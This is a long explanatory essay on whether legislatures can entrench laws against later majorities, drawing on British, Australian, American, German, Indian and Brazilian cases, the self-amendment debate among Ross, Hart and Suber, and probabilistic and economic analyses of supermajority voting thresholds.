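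An earlier parliament had bound a later one, but only with the help of a British statute. The Colonial Laws Validity Act, which the British Parliament passed in 1865, allowed colonial legislatures to change their own constitutions only in the manner and form that the law then in force required. The judges were enforcing that act, which New South Wales could not repeal, so the case does not show that a parliament subject to no higher law can bind its successors. In the High Court, Justice Dixon considered what would happen if the British Parliament imposed a similar referendum requirement on itself. He thought it would be unlawful to present a repealing bill for royal assent without the referendum, but he left open what the courts should do if the monarch assented anyway.

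British judges returned to the question in *R (Jackson) v Attorney General* (2005). The Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 allow most bills to become law without the consent of the House of Lords, after a delay. Supporters of hunting argued unsuccessfully that the 1949 Act was invalid, and therefore that the ban on hunting with dogs passed under it was too. Since Parliament had made it easier to pass a law, some of the judges wondered whether it could also make it harder. Lord Steyn said that Parliament could require a two-thirds majority in both houses for a specific purpose, and that nobody could then disregard the requirement. Baroness Hale thought that Parliament might very well be able to require a special majority or a referendum, but did not decide the question. Lord Hope repeated the traditional view that Parliament cannot enact something that a later statute on the same subject cannot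 repeal. These remarks were not necessary to the decision, so they do not bind later courts.

The comparison between making legislation easier and making it harder is also weaker than it seems. When Parliament created a way to pass bills without the Lords' consent, it kept the ordinary procedure, so later Parliaments lost nothing, whereas a two-thirds requirement stops them from legislating by simple majority.

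### The two-thirds rule that Parliament went around

A British government bypassed the two-thirds rule in the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 without asking a court to decide who was right in *Jackson*. The act set general elections five years apart. An earlier election could take place if the House of Commons lost confidence in the government and did not express confidence in a government within 14 days. Otherwise, an early election required a motion supported by two thirds of all the seats in the House, or 434 out of 650. Theresa May's motion in 2017 received 522 votes.

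Boris Johnson, who led a government without a majority, tried three times in the autumn of 2019 to call an election. His motions received 298, 293 and 299 votes, each time more than were cast against, but well short of the 434 required. The day after the third defeat, his government introduced a short bill to hold an election on 12 December "in consequence of the passing of this Act". As an ordinary bill, it needed only a majority of those voting. It passed the Commons that evening by 438 votes to 20 and became law two days later.

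The final vote would have met the threshold, but the government did not need to count on that when it introduced the bill. Unlike the motions, the bill also wrote the election date into law. This appealed to many opposition members because, under the 2011 act, the prime minister would have recommended the date after the vote, and they did not trust him to do so.

The threshold still affected events for about eight weeks. The first motion for an election failed despite a vote of 298 to 56 in favour. It might also have failed under a simple-majority rule, because many of the opposition members who abstained would probably have voted against it. They knew that abstaining was enough to defeat it under the existing threshold.

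The 2011 act did not test either of Hart's readings, because it required two thirds only for a motion, not for a bill, and did not protect itself against amendment. Oregon's rainy day fund has the same gap. If the 2011 act had also required 434 votes in the Commons for any statute calling an early election, and the later bill had passed with 320, a court might have had to choose between Lord Steyn's view and Lord Hope's. Parliament repealed the 2011 act by ordinary legislation in 2022.

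### The case for allowing entrenchment

Most American legal scholars accept the traditional rule that one legislature cannot bind the next, but Posner and Vermeule argue that Congress should be free to do so as long as it respects the rest of the Constitution. They find nothing in the constitutional text that forbids it. They also reject the argument that all legislatures must have equal power, because a rule that lets every legislature bind its successors treats them all alike. Earlier legislatures would have more influence in practice, but they always do, because they make their choices when fewer matters are settled.

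Posner and Vermeule also argue from sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a fixed date. Everyone agrees that Congress may pass these. A sunset clause prevents a later Congress from keeping a law by doing nothing, just as an entrenching clause prevents it from ending a law by voting to repeal it, and Posner and Vermeule see no good reason to accept one and forbid the other. But a simple majority can pass an expired law again, whereas it cannot repeal an entrenched one. They would reply that this objection assumes a later majority ought to get its way. That is true, but it also means that the sunset clause does not settle the argument in their favor.

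They argue that entrenchment can be good policy. Members of Congress may all agree that the country has too many military bases, while each expects to give in to local pressure when a base in their own district is due to close. A binding decision made beforehand could help all of them. Entrenchment can also leave a later majority better off. A Congress that wants to convince foreign enemies of its resolve might station troops abroad, knowing that withdrawal would be politically difficult, or pass a large military budget that only two thirds of a later Congress could cut. If the later majority would prefer the budget, a ban on entrenchment harms it by making its predecessor more likely to send troops.

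The main premise is that an entrenching clause burdens future legislatures in substantially the same way as laying gravel in a park to keep bicycles out. This premise is hardest to defend when considering who bears the cost. A legislature that lays gravel has to pay for it, and any later majority can remove it if it wants bicycles enough to pay. Writing "two thirds" into a bill costs almost nothing. If 60 members of the next 100-member council want a change, they need seven more votes. They may be able to win those votes with favours, but only if seven of their opponents are willing to deal.

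The ease of entrenching a law matters most when a majority expects to lose office, because it will not have to govern under the entrenched law. Posner and Vermeule answer that no special prohibition stops a reckless majority from giving away the treasury or abolishing the army. But voters would feel those acts at once, while the harm from an entrenched law may appear only after the majority that passed it has left office.

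### Replies from the defenders of the rule

Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, argue that entrenchment would let Congress pass constitutional amendments by majority vote. In earlier work, quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013), they similarly argued that if the Senate could pass a binding rule against tax increases, the rule would work exactly like a constitutional prohibition, but without the procedure the Constitution requires for amendments.

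Posner and Vermeule reply that an entrenched statute could not do everything an amendment can. It could not abolish free speech, for example, and a later amendment could override it. They are right that the two differ, but on a subject such as taxes, where Congress already has the power to act, both would restrain the next majority in the same way. The objection is strong for those subjects if one accepts that only the Constitution may restrain a later Congress, which is the point in dispute.

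Both sides also claim James Madison's support. Posner and Vermeule cite his reply to Jefferson, which places some irrevocable laws in a class between the constitution and ordinary legislation. Rappaport and McGinnis cite other early comments of his as evidence that the framers adopted the traditional rule. The reply supports Posner and Vermeule less than they suggest, because Madison wrote of laws "involving stipulations" that made them irrevocable, which sounds more like a contract or a public debt than a clause against repeal.

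Rappaport and McGinnis would allow some entrenchments as a matter of policy. They propose a strong presumption that an entrenchment is desirable only if it is symmetric, meaning that the legislature must pass the measure by the same supermajority needed to repeal it. A council could then protect its emergency fund with a 67-vote rule if adopting the rule had also required 67 votes, but a bare majority of 51 could not impose it. This would stop a party from using its last weeks in office to lock in its preferences.

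The proposal depends on the premise that measures needing a supermajority will usually be better, and by enough to outweigh the danger of being unable to repeal them. The premise is plausible for partisan schemes, because their sponsors would have to win over some opponents. It is weaker when the people who would pay for a measure have no vote on it. Members of both parties might agree on generous pensions for current staff and leave later taxpayers to fund them. Wide agreement also does not guarantee that a measure will suit new conditions, which was the problem with Friedman's proposed rule for the money supply.

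Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003), in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, rely on a clause of the Constitution that lets each house of Congress determine the rules of its proceedings. As Doran reports their argument, the clause guarantees every Congress the same full authority over how it passes laws, so an earlier Congress cannot impose a two-thirds requirement on a later one. Doran objects that this is circular. The clause could also mean that a house may adopt rules that last beyond the next election, in which case denying it that power would violate the clause. He is right that the wording permits both readings, which correspond to Hart's two parliaments.

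Roberts and Chemerinsky also warn that a radical majority might hold power briefly and entrench its policies, leaving later legislatures unable to respond to changed conditions or a new national consensus. This argument does not depend on how one reads the clause. Doran points out that its force varies with the subject. A government that borrows money gains a good deal from a firm promise to repay, but it may need to change its national security policy quickly.

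Doran thinks the debate has little practical importance for Congress. He distinguishes hard entrenchment, which binds a later majority, from soft entrenchment, which only makes change more difficult. Each house judges whether it has followed its own procedures, so he argues that if a later Congress ignored a two-thirds clause and treated its bill as passed, the bill would be law. That Congress could instead obey the clause, but it would be choosing to treat itself as bound.

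His example of soft entrenchment is the Budget Control Act of 2011, which capped some federal spending for ten years and required automatic cuts if a later Congress exceeded the caps. Congress relaxed the caps for 2014 and 2015, then for 2016 and 2017, and again for 2018 and 2019. Each time it had to pass a new law, which was evidently not a large obstacle.

Doran's argument works better for voting rules than for bans on a particular policy. Suppose Congress declares that some land must remain a park forever, and a later Congress sells it by an ordinary statute. Both statutes passed correctly, so a court could not decide which one prevails by appealing to Congress's control of its own procedure. Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether courts should enforce entrenched statutes, but they hold that a later Congress would be legally bound even if no court could make it comply. This might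 not satisfy a lender who needed to rely on Congress's promise.

### Changing the law and paying for it

A government can also bind its successors by contract. The later legislature remains free to change the law, but it must compensate the people to whom its predecessor made a promise. *Winstar* arose from the collapse of many American thrifts (savings banks) in the 1980s. The federal insurer lacked the money to pay all their depositors, so regulators encouraged healthier institutions to take over failing ones. In return, regulators let the buyers count "supervisory goodwill", roughly the amount by which a failed thrift's debts exceeded its assets, towards their legally required capital. In 1989 Congress sharply restricted this practice. Three institutions sued, including two that regulators had seized for lack of capital.

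The Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract, and the new law stayed in force. Justice Souter's leading opinion interpreted the agreements as promises to cover the buyers' losses if the rules changed, not promises to keep the rules the same, so enforcing them took no legislative power from Congress. Posner and Vermeule attribute the result to the constitutional ban on laws that impair contracts, but the text of that ban mentions only the states, and the federal government was liable under ordinary contract law.

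Requiring a council to pay damages for breaking a promise can lead to different decisions than requiring a supermajority to break it. Suppose a council promises a brewery the use of a spring for ten years, and the brewery would lose $3 million if the town took the water back. During a drought, the water becomes worth $5 million to the town. If the council has to pay damages, it can take the water, compensate the brewery and leave the town $2 million better off. If it wants the water only for a golf course, worth $1 million, it does better to keep the promise. If the promise is instead protected by a rule that takes 67 votes to change, 60 members cannot take the water even in the drought, but 67 can take it for the golf course and pay nothing.

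Damages thus leave room for a successor with better information while discouraging one that merely has different aims. But they discourage it only if the people deciding care about the cost, which taxpayers pay, often long after the legislators who broke the promise have left office. Glendale Federal, one of the institutions in *Winstar*, won about $909 million in 1999. An appeals court rejected the calculation, and the award ended at about $381 million in 2004, fifteen years after Congress changed the law. Nobody who voted in 1989 could have known the amount. Congress permits such lawsuits by statute, and a later Congress could withdraw that permission, although the government's lenders and contractors would certainly notice.

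A contract protects only the parties to it. As Posner and Vermeule note, the law does not treat expectations based on an ordinary statute as property, so people who merely benefited from a statute have no claim when Congress repeals it. Residents who rely on the council's emergency fund are in the same position. If the next council spends the money on a tax cut, they may suffer in the next flood, but the council has broken no contract with them. The earlier council could have promised its bondholders to maintain the fund. The bondholders could then claim damages, but only for their own loss, which might be a slightly riskier bond. Those damages might be too small to deter the next council from cutting taxes.

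## Rules that protect themselves against amendment

Where courts enforce special voting rules, the council might protect its emergency fund through its charter instead of a contract. Suppose clause A reserves the fund for emergencies, and clause B requires 67 of the 100 votes to change clause A. The charter sets no special threshold for changing clause B, so 51 votes are enough. A later majority of 55 that wants a tax cut cannot repeal clause A directly, but it can repeal clause B first, after which 51 votes are enough to repeal clause A. Both steps follow the rules, and some constitutional lawyers call this a double amendment.

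The council could add a clause C that requires 67 votes to change clause B. The 55 members would then repeal C, B and A in that order. Each further clause would force them to hold one more ballot, but they would not need more supporters, because nothing protects the last clause added.

A clause that refers to itself can end this regress. If clause B reads "changing clause A or this clause requires 67 votes", the 55 members have no unprotected clause to start with. In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, the philosopher Peter Suber (1990) examined how legal systems handle rules that apply to themselves. According to his chapter *Omnipotence and Immutability*, companies that require a supermajority to change their basic rules usually protect that requirement with the same supermajority. The New South Wales referendum law of 1929 also covered its own repeal, so Labor's attempt at a two-step repeal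 failed in *Trethowan*.

A rule that protects itself against amendment can still fail if a simple majority can change the membership of the legislature that votes on it. South Africa's first constitution, a British statute of 1909, required two thirds of the members of both houses, sitting together, to take voting rights from Cape residents because of their race, or to change the two-thirds requirement itself. In 1951 Parliament used simple majorities to move the Cape's Coloured voters (the official term for people of mixed descent) to a separate electoral roll, and the country's highest court held the law invalid in *Harris v. Dönges* (1952). The government eventually got its two thirds by packing parliament, as Suber recounts. It used an ordinary statute to nearly double the size of the Senate, whose composition the constitution had not protected.

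### When a clause does not mention itself

Many protective clauses do not say whether they protect themselves. One section of New Mexico's 1911 constitution set out the ordinary amendment procedure, and another said that only a convention could change that procedure. Nothing expressly protected the second section. In 1970 the state's attorney general advised that an ordinary amendment could repeal the second section, which would allow a later ordinary amendment to change the procedure itself, as Suber reports in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*. The opinion was only advisory, and attempts to repeal the section failed in 1965, 1970 and 1971.

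Brazilian scholars have argued over the same question. Brazil's constitution forbids amendments aimed at abolishing the federal form of the state, free and regular elections, the separation of powers or individual rights, but it does not forbid amending the clause that lists these protections. The jurist Ferreira Filho concluded that Congress could delete federalism from the list and then abolish the federation. He thought the omission was deliberate, because some other constitutions do protect the equivalent clause from amendment.

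Afonso da Silva (2004), in *A Fossilised Constitution?*, argues that a body with delegated power cannot alter the limits of that power. A president may not extend his own powers, even if no article expressly forbids it. Congress likewise received its power to amend from the assembly that wrote the constitution, so on his view only that assembly could relax the restrictions on amendment. A constitution that lists its protecting clause among the provisions that cannot be amended would therefore only be stating a rule that applies anyway.

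This argument explains why a two-step repeal looks like a trick, but it also rules out changes that involve no trick. Afonso da Silva accepts that it forbids a legislature to make later amendments harder as well as easier, since either would alter the limits it received. Yet Suber, in his chapter *Self-Application*, counted 47 American states that had used their amendment clauses to change those same clauses. At the time of his count, no one had challenged the practice in court.

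### Ross's argument that an amendment rule cannot change itself

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross went further in 1969, arguing that such changes are logically impossible. Suppose the council's charter allows amendments by 67 votes, and 67 members want to raise the threshold to 75. Ross would set out their decision as a deduction:

1. The charter may be amended by 67 votes, and in no other way.
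2. 67 members have voted to replace this rule with one that requires 75 votes.
3. Therefore the charter may be amended by 75 votes, and in no other way.

The conclusion contradicts the opening premise. A valid deduction from true premises cannot contradict one of them, so the deduction fails. Ross believed that a new law gets its validity from an older one through a deduction of this kind, so he inferred that the 67-vote rule cannot make the 75-vote rule valid.

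He also gave the example of a son who must obey his father in everything, and whose father orders him to stop obeying. If the son now does as he likes because his father told him to, he is still following his father's orders, and his father can end his freedom with another order.

Ross also objected that sentences about themselves have no meaning. To understand "this sentence is false", a reader has to know which sentence it is about. The only answer is the same sentence, which raises the same question again, so the reader would never reach a definite claim that could be true or false.

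Article 88 of the Danish constitution contained the amendment procedure, and Ross knew that Danes expected to follow that procedure to amend article 88 itself. To explain how this could be lawful, he proposed that the article rested on a more basic, unwritten rule. Under this rule, people had to obey the authority that article 88 set up until that authority named a successor, then obey the successor until it named another, and so on. Similarly, parents might tell their children to obey a babysitter, or anyone she puts in charge if she has to leave. Children who obey her replacement are still following their parents' instruction. On this account, the authority to amend article 88 comes from the unwritten rule, which nobody can change, so article 88 never amends itself.

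The proposal removes the contradiction, but there is little reason to believe that the rule exists. In *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, Suber objects that Ross's only reason for positing the rule is that his theory needs it. Afonso da Silva reports a criticism by the philosopher Norbert Hoerster, who imagined a community that founds a state on a desert island and replaces its amendment clause about once a generation. After a hundred generations, people would judge the current clause's validity by whether the community now treats it as binding, not by what the founders had assumed.

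### Which premise the critics reject

One reply is that the two voting rules never apply at the same time. *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law* (Ratti, 2019) attributes a version of this reply to the legal theorist Eugenio Bulygin, who held that "the constitution" refers to one set of rules before the amendment and another afterwards. This rejects Ross's assumption that the premise and the conclusion are about the same thing. A rule that 67 votes are enough until Monday night does not contradict a rule that 75 are necessary from Tuesday.

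Ratti objects that the reply assumes the new rule replaces the old one. The objection is fair against Ross's bare example, but a real council can easily answer it by stating in the amendment that the old threshold no longer applies. Many legal systems would reach the same result through the last-in-time rule. Suber objects instead that the old and new rules must still appear together in the deduction that makes the new one valid. But they don't conflict there if the opening premise is that 67 votes are enough *until* 67 members adopt another rule. That wording makes the rule refer to its own replacement. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015) similarly argues that self-reference in an amendment rule represents the passage of time, for which elementary logic has no notation.

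Hart rejected two of Ross's premises. One was that self-reference always makes a sentence meaningless. For example, "Changing clause A or this clause requires 67 votes" refers to clause A as well as to itself, so a reader can tell what it requires. Suber thinks Hart was clearly right about this.

Hart also doubted that legislators make laws by deduction. When 67 members vote for a new threshold, they are exercising a power, not proving a conclusion already contained in the old rule, and the result can differ from anything that was law before.

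Suber develops this objection by supposing that every valid law had to be deduced from an earlier valid law. The chain of laws could then have no beginning, and since no legal system has an infinite history, no law would be valid. If some fundamental laws were exempt from the requirement, everything that followed from them would already be law, and legislators could never make anything new.

Unlike Bulygin, Suber grants that self-amendment involves a real contradiction, but he rejects Ross's premise that whatever is logically impossible is also legally impossible. Officials and citizens in the 47 states treat the new amendment clauses as law, which is strong evidence against that premise and enough to defeat Ross's conclusion about law. It is not evidence that the contradiction is real, since the states would have behaved the same way if Bulygin were right.

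### Acceptance as the ground of a legal order

Hart held that acceptance, rather than deduction, makes the most basic rules law. Judges and other officials use certain rules as common standards for deciding what counts as law, and they criticise one another for departing from them. Ordinary citizens may know little about these rules and mostly need only go along with them. Suber, in *Hart's Theory of Acceptance*, recalls Hart's comparison with the metal bar in Paris that once defined the metre. Nobody could prove the bar was a metre long by measuring it against itself. It was a metre long because people agreed to use it as the standard.

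Suber thinks acceptance can make any rule law directly, even one that officials adopted in breach of earlier rules. He compares a constitution to a contract with a clause forbidding revocation. The parties can agree to drop that clause because their agreement gave the contract its force.

Acceptance in this sense explains why a rule is law, but it does not require moral approval or show that the rule is just. It is also of limited help to a judge who must rule on a disputed amendment before anyone knows whether people will accept it. Hart wrote that "all that succeeds is success" when courts settle unforeseen questions about the most fundamental rules. He conceded that courts may gain the authority to decide such questions only afterwards, because people accept the decision.

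### Clauses that forbid any change

The council's 67-vote rule is an example of what Suber calls incomplete entrenchment, which makes a change harder but leaves a lawful way to achieve it. Complete entrenchment allows no lawful change. In practice, incomplete entrenchment can protect a provision almost as well as complete entrenchment. Suber imagines a constitution that permits slavery, guarantees freedom of religion, and requires the approval of 80% of voters in a referendum to repeal either provision. Voters would soon repeal the first, but the second might be as safe as if the constitution had forbidden any change to it.

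Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution since 1949, forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the principle that the states take part in legislation, or the principles in articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. The Federal Constitutional Court can annul amendments that violate the article, so how much it protects depends on how the judges read it. In 1970 they considered an amendment that allowed secret surveillance and had a parliamentary body review it instead of the courts. Five of the eight judges upheld the amendment on a narrow reading of article 79(3), and Afonso da Silva reports that German lawyers almost unanimously rejected the decision.

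Article 79(3) does not list itself among the things it protects, so its own protection rests on interpretation. Few German scholars think this omission permits a two-step repeal, which would remove the article first and then what it protects. The constitutions of three German states, Hesse, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen, expressly protect their own protecting clauses.

Article V of the US Constitution provides that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The entrenchment is incomplete, because Wyoming, for example, could agree to give up one of its two senators. An ordinary amendment needs two thirds of each house of Congress and the approval of 38 of the 50 states. The clause does not expressly protect itself, so one ordinary amendment might delete it and a second might then reduce Wyoming's representation over Wyoming's objection. Suber thinks the wording does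 not settle whether this is permitted.

No court has had to apply the clause, so it is also unclear who would enforce it. In *Coleman v. Miller* (1939), the Supreme Court left to Congress certain disputes about whether states had validly ratified an amendment. If the Court took the same view of the Senate clause, Wyoming would have to appeal to Congress, which had proposed the amendment.

In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), India's Supreme Court limited Parliament's power to amend the constitution, although the text lists no unamendable provisions. By seven votes to six, the Court held that Parliament may amend any part of the constitution but may not destroy its "basic structure", which the Court itself defines and protects. The judges did not agree on a complete list of its features, though various judges mentioned democracy, federalism and the separation of powers.

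A court that annuls a properly adopted amendment seems to say that the constitution blocks its own amendment procedure. *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* examines how the power to amend can be both supreme and limited. The Indian judges answered that it is not supreme. Parliament tested this in 1976 with an amendment declaring that its amending power had no limits and that no court could question an amendment. In *Minerva Mills v. Union of India* (1980), the Court struck down both provisions, reasoning that a body with limited power cannot use it to make that power unlimited. Afonso da Silva later made the same argument about Brazil.

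The Indian doctrine protects itself more firmly than either written clause does, because it has no text for Parliament to delete as the first step of a two-step repeal. But it depends entirely on the judges, who can extend it to suit themselves. Critics accused them of doing so in 2015, when they struck down an amendment that would have reduced their control over judicial appointments. A later bench could also abandon the doctrine without any amendment.

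### What no clause can prevent

An entrenched clause can at most rule out changes within its own legal order, and cannot stop people from replacing that order. The Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, required every state legislature to confirm any alteration. In 1787 the Philadelphia convention proposed a new constitution that would take effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it, though only among the states that had done so. The new government began work in 1789, before North Carolina and Rhode Island had ratified. This was unlawful under the Articles, but American officials long ago stopped applying them.

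A constitution can also be replaced through what looks like ordinary legal procedure. In 1985 Brazil's Congress amended its military-era constitution to summon an assembly that would write a new one. Afonso da Silva argues that the old constitution could not have authorised its own destruction, so the amendment was a usurpation of power, even though it ended an illegitimate regime. He would say the same of any successful attempt to remove an unamendable clause. Suber could describe those events as a lawful change that became valid through acceptance. They disagree about whether to call the result a new legal order, but both hold that the old clause cannot prevent the change if officials and citizens accept it.

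Acceptance of a rule can change while its text stays the same. Two attorneys general of New Mexico concluded that the state's legislature could propose constitutional amendments only in odd-numbered years. The legislature proposed eight in 1970 anyway. Suber reports that the attorney general then in office stood by that interpretation but doubted that a court would annul any amendments that voters ratified.

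Protective clauses still influence what people accept. If the council's charter lets 55 members repeal the clause protecting the fund, the treasurer has no legal reason to refuse once they repeal it and order him to spend the money. If the clause also protects itself from repeal, the same 55 members must ask him to ignore the charter and hope that the auditors and judges ignore it too. The clause works only because some of these officials might refuse, so it is weakest when the majority can replace them first, much as South Africa's government changed the balance of votes in the Senate.

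Self-reference has different consequences in mathematics than in law. Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs, holds whether or not anyone accepts it. Suber points out that people can change a legal rule by counting votes but cannot change a logical rule that way. Judges who face a puzzle about an amendment clause can settle it with a decision that others follow. Mathematicians who dislike a limit on what their theory can prove can choose different axioms, but that gives them a different theory, and Löb's theorem also applies to it if it is strong enough to formalize reasoning about its own proofs in the usual way.

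## How a supermajority threshold works

A blocking minority is a group large enough to stop a change, such as any 34 of the council's 100 members when spending the reserve takes 67 votes. In a body of n members where a change needs q votes, the smallest blocking minority has n − q + 1 members. The council's would be 50 members if a change needed a bare majority of 51, and one member if it needed unanimity. These figures assume that the threshold is based on the full membership, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. If the charter instead requires two thirds of the votes cast, and only 60 members vote, 40 can approve the spending and 21 can block it.

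### How often 67 votes form

Suppose a proposal needs at least q votes from a body of 100 members, and each member supports it with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that exactly k members support it is the number of ways to choose k members from 100, multiplied by pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ. The chance that the proposal passes is the sum of these chances for every k from q to 100.

| Chance that each member supports the proposal | At least 51 votes | At least 67 votes |
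|---|---|---|
| 45% | 13% | under 0.01% |
| 55% | 82% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 9% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 78% |

The higher threshold makes a proposal with modest support much less likely to pass, but has a fairly small effect on one with broad support. It matters even more when the council can vote repeatedly on something irreversible. At 45% support, a proposal that needed a bare majority would probably fail in any given year. But if members decided afresh at each of five annual budgets, it would have a 51% chance of passing at least once, and no later council could vote the money back. Under the 67-vote rule, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts would be less than 1 in 10,000.

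Real councillors read the same forecasts and belong to parties, so their opinions are not independent. Suppose a revenue forecast comes out just before the vote. Half the time it is encouraging and each member supports the spending with probability 70%; the other half it is gloomy and the probability is 40%. Average support is still 55%, but the proposal now gets at least 51 votes only about 51% of the time, and at least 67 votes about 39% of the time, compared with 1% if opinions were independent. If all the members always voted alike, the proposal would pass 55% of the time under any threshold, including unanimity.

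Party loyalty can make a supermajority impossible to reach. If one party holds 60 of 100 seats, the other holds 40, and they never vote together, the larger party can pass anything that needs 51 votes but nothing that needs 67. So nobody can tell from the threshold alone how strongly it binds a successor.

### When blocking good changes is worth it

A proposal meets a supermajority threshold if enough members support it, whether or not they are right. But wide support can be a sign that they are right. *Aggregating Information by Voting* recounts an argument that Nicolas de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, made in 1785. If many people independently judge which of two policies is better, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the better policy will almost surely win a majority.

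If Condorcet's conditions held, the council would have little use for a 67-vote rule. If each member judged correctly 60% of the time, for example, a bare majority would adopt 97% of good changes and fewer than 2% of bad ones, while the 67-vote rule would block nearly all the bad changes but also 91% of the good ones. The case for a high threshold therefore depends on members sharing a mistake or wanting different things.

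Optimistic forecasts might, for example, make bad proposals look better than they are. Suppose each member supports a bad proposal with probability 55% and a good one with probability 70%, and that half of all proposals are good. Out of 100 proposals, all 50 good ones and about 41 bad ones would pass under a bare-majority rule. Under the 67-vote rule, about 39 good ones and hardly any bad ones would pass. If a good change gains as much as a bad one loses, the higher threshold is clearly better.

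The supermajority threshold becomes less attractive as the status quo gets worse, because more of the possible changes are improvements. If 90 of the 100 proposals were good, a bare majority would adopt all 90 along with about 8 bad ones, while the 67-vote rule would adopt only about 70 good ones. With these probabilities, the bare majority does better once more than about 79% of proposals are good. A bad status quo can also make each missed improvement more harmful. If missing a good change does four times as much harm as adopting a bad one, the bare majority does better once more than about 48% of proposals are good.

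Rappaport and McGinnis's premise that a supermajority requirement improves legislation holds in this model only if better measures attract more votes. If each member supported a tax cut before an election with probability 70%, but repairs to a dam whose crack only engineers can see with probability 55%, the 67-vote rule would pass the tax cut 78% of the time and the repairs 1% of the time.

The threshold can also change what people propose and how they vote. A mayor who needs 67 votes will probably write a different budget from one who needs 51. According to *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014), earlier research on voters with different information took the proposal as given when it concluded that majority rule uses that information efficiently in large groups and unanimity does not.

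*The option to wait in collective decisions* (Messner and Polborn, 2008) studies an irreversible project that voters can carry out now or postpone until they know more about whether they want it. It finds that a supermajority rule may make individual voters less cautious in the first vote. One reason is that a member who waits under a 67-vote rule may later decide that she wants the project, only to find that 34 colleagues do not. She might therefore vote for it while she is still unsure.

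### Choosing a threshold by its costs

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask which voting rule a self-interested person would choose before knowing which side they would be on in later votes. The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* compares two costs of each possible threshold.

External costs are the losses a person expects from decisions that other people make. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town in which any resident can order street repairs and everyone pays for them through the property tax. Each resident gets the full benefit of a better street but pays only part of the bill, so the town spends too much on streets. The more people who must agree, the fewer such decisions go through. If everyone must agree, external costs fall to zero, because each person can veto anything that would hurt them.

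Decision-making costs are the time and effort people spend reaching agreement, plus the value of the bargains they fail to make. These costs rise slowly at first as the required majority grows, because if someone demands too much for their vote, the others can turn to somebody else. Near unanimity there is nobody else to turn to, so each holdout can try to claim most of the benefit, and the costs become extremely high.

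A rational person picks the threshold with the lowest total cost. For example, a resident might estimate the costs of two kinds of decision as follows, in hundreds of dollars.

| Votes required | Reaching agreement | Unwanted street repairs | Total for repairs | Unwanted seizures of land | Total for seizures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 60 | 64 |
| 67 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 35 | 43 |
| 90 | 25 | 1 | 26 | 8 | 33 |
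| 100 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

This resident would want a bare majority for street repairs and about 90 votes for taking land. Buchanan and Tullock likewise expect people to want stricter rules for decisions that might take away their property or other rights. They explain in *The Rule of Unanimity* that everyone should prefer unanimity if bargaining took no time or effort. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they add that if the effort of bargaining were all that mattered, it would be best to let one person decide everything.

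They also argue that a strict rule can make people willing to give a government more power. A taxpayer who would never let 51 councillors control a large reserve might agree to create one if spending it required 67 votes.

However, a veto protects people only against change. If a resident's house will flood unless the town builds a wall, the power to block the wall doesn't help her. Buchanan and Tullock's method can allow for her loss, because they count it as a result of failing to reach a bargain, but someone who thinks only about unwelcome decisions will set the threshold too high.

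A bare majority is the lowest threshold that prevents two opposing groups from each having enough votes. In a body of 100, if 49 votes were enough, 49 members could open the reserve and another 49 could close it again. Buchanan and Tullock nevertheless saw nothing special about simple majority rule and thought 51% hardly better than 49%. Majority rule also produces the greatest total satisfaction if every member cares equally about getting their way, because the larger group always wins. That argument weakens when a few people would lose far more than the others gain, as when a council takes their land.

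Buchanan and Tullock's account works best when people cannot predict whether they will usually win or lose. They accept that it has little relevance to a society with a permanent dominant group, whose members would know that a low threshold favoured them. *Voting as a Lottery* (Attanasi, Corazzini and Passarelli, 2016) similarly concludes that voters who feel powerful prefer lower thresholds, while those who dislike risk or distrust the majority prefer higher ones.

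### Why 64% can be enough to prevent cycles

A council also needs its decisions to stay decided long enough to carry them out, and majority rule does not guarantee this. Suppose it can spend the reserve on a flood wall, a school or a road. The members rank the projects in this way:

- 34 members prefer the wall, then the school, then the road;
- 33 members prefer the school, then the road, then the wall;
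- 33 members prefer the road, then the wall, then the school.

Sixty-seven members prefer the wall to the school, 67 prefer the school to the road, and 66 prefer the road to the wall. Whatever the council chooses, a majority wants to replace it. Political theorists call this a voting cycle.

A 67-vote rule barely prevents the cycle, because only 66 members prefer the road to the wall, and it would not prevent a longer cycle. Suppose there are ten projects and ten groups of ten members. Each group ranks the projects in the same circular order but starts one place further along. Then 90 members prefer each project to the next one, and 90 prefer the tenth to the first. With 100 projects and 100 groups of one member, the figure would be 99, so only a unanimity rule prevents every possible cycle.

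Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) prove in *On 64%-Majority Rule* that a 64% threshold prevents cycles if voters are sufficiently alike. They assume that each voter has a favourite combination of policies, such as a certain amount of spending on flood defences and another on schools, and prefers whichever proposal is closer to it. They also assume that these favourites fill a region without gaps. The density of voters midway between any two points in the region must be at least the average of the densities at those points, which rules out separate hostile camps.

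Suppose, for example, that voters' favourite budgets are spread evenly over a triangle and the current budget lies at its centre of gravity, the average of those favourites. A rival budget wins the voters whose favourites are closer to it than to the current budget. Those favourites all lie on one side of a straight line between the two budgets, in a part of the triangle that excludes the centre. A straight line through the centre of gravity leaves at most five ninths of the triangle's area on either side, so no rival can win more than about 56% of the vote.

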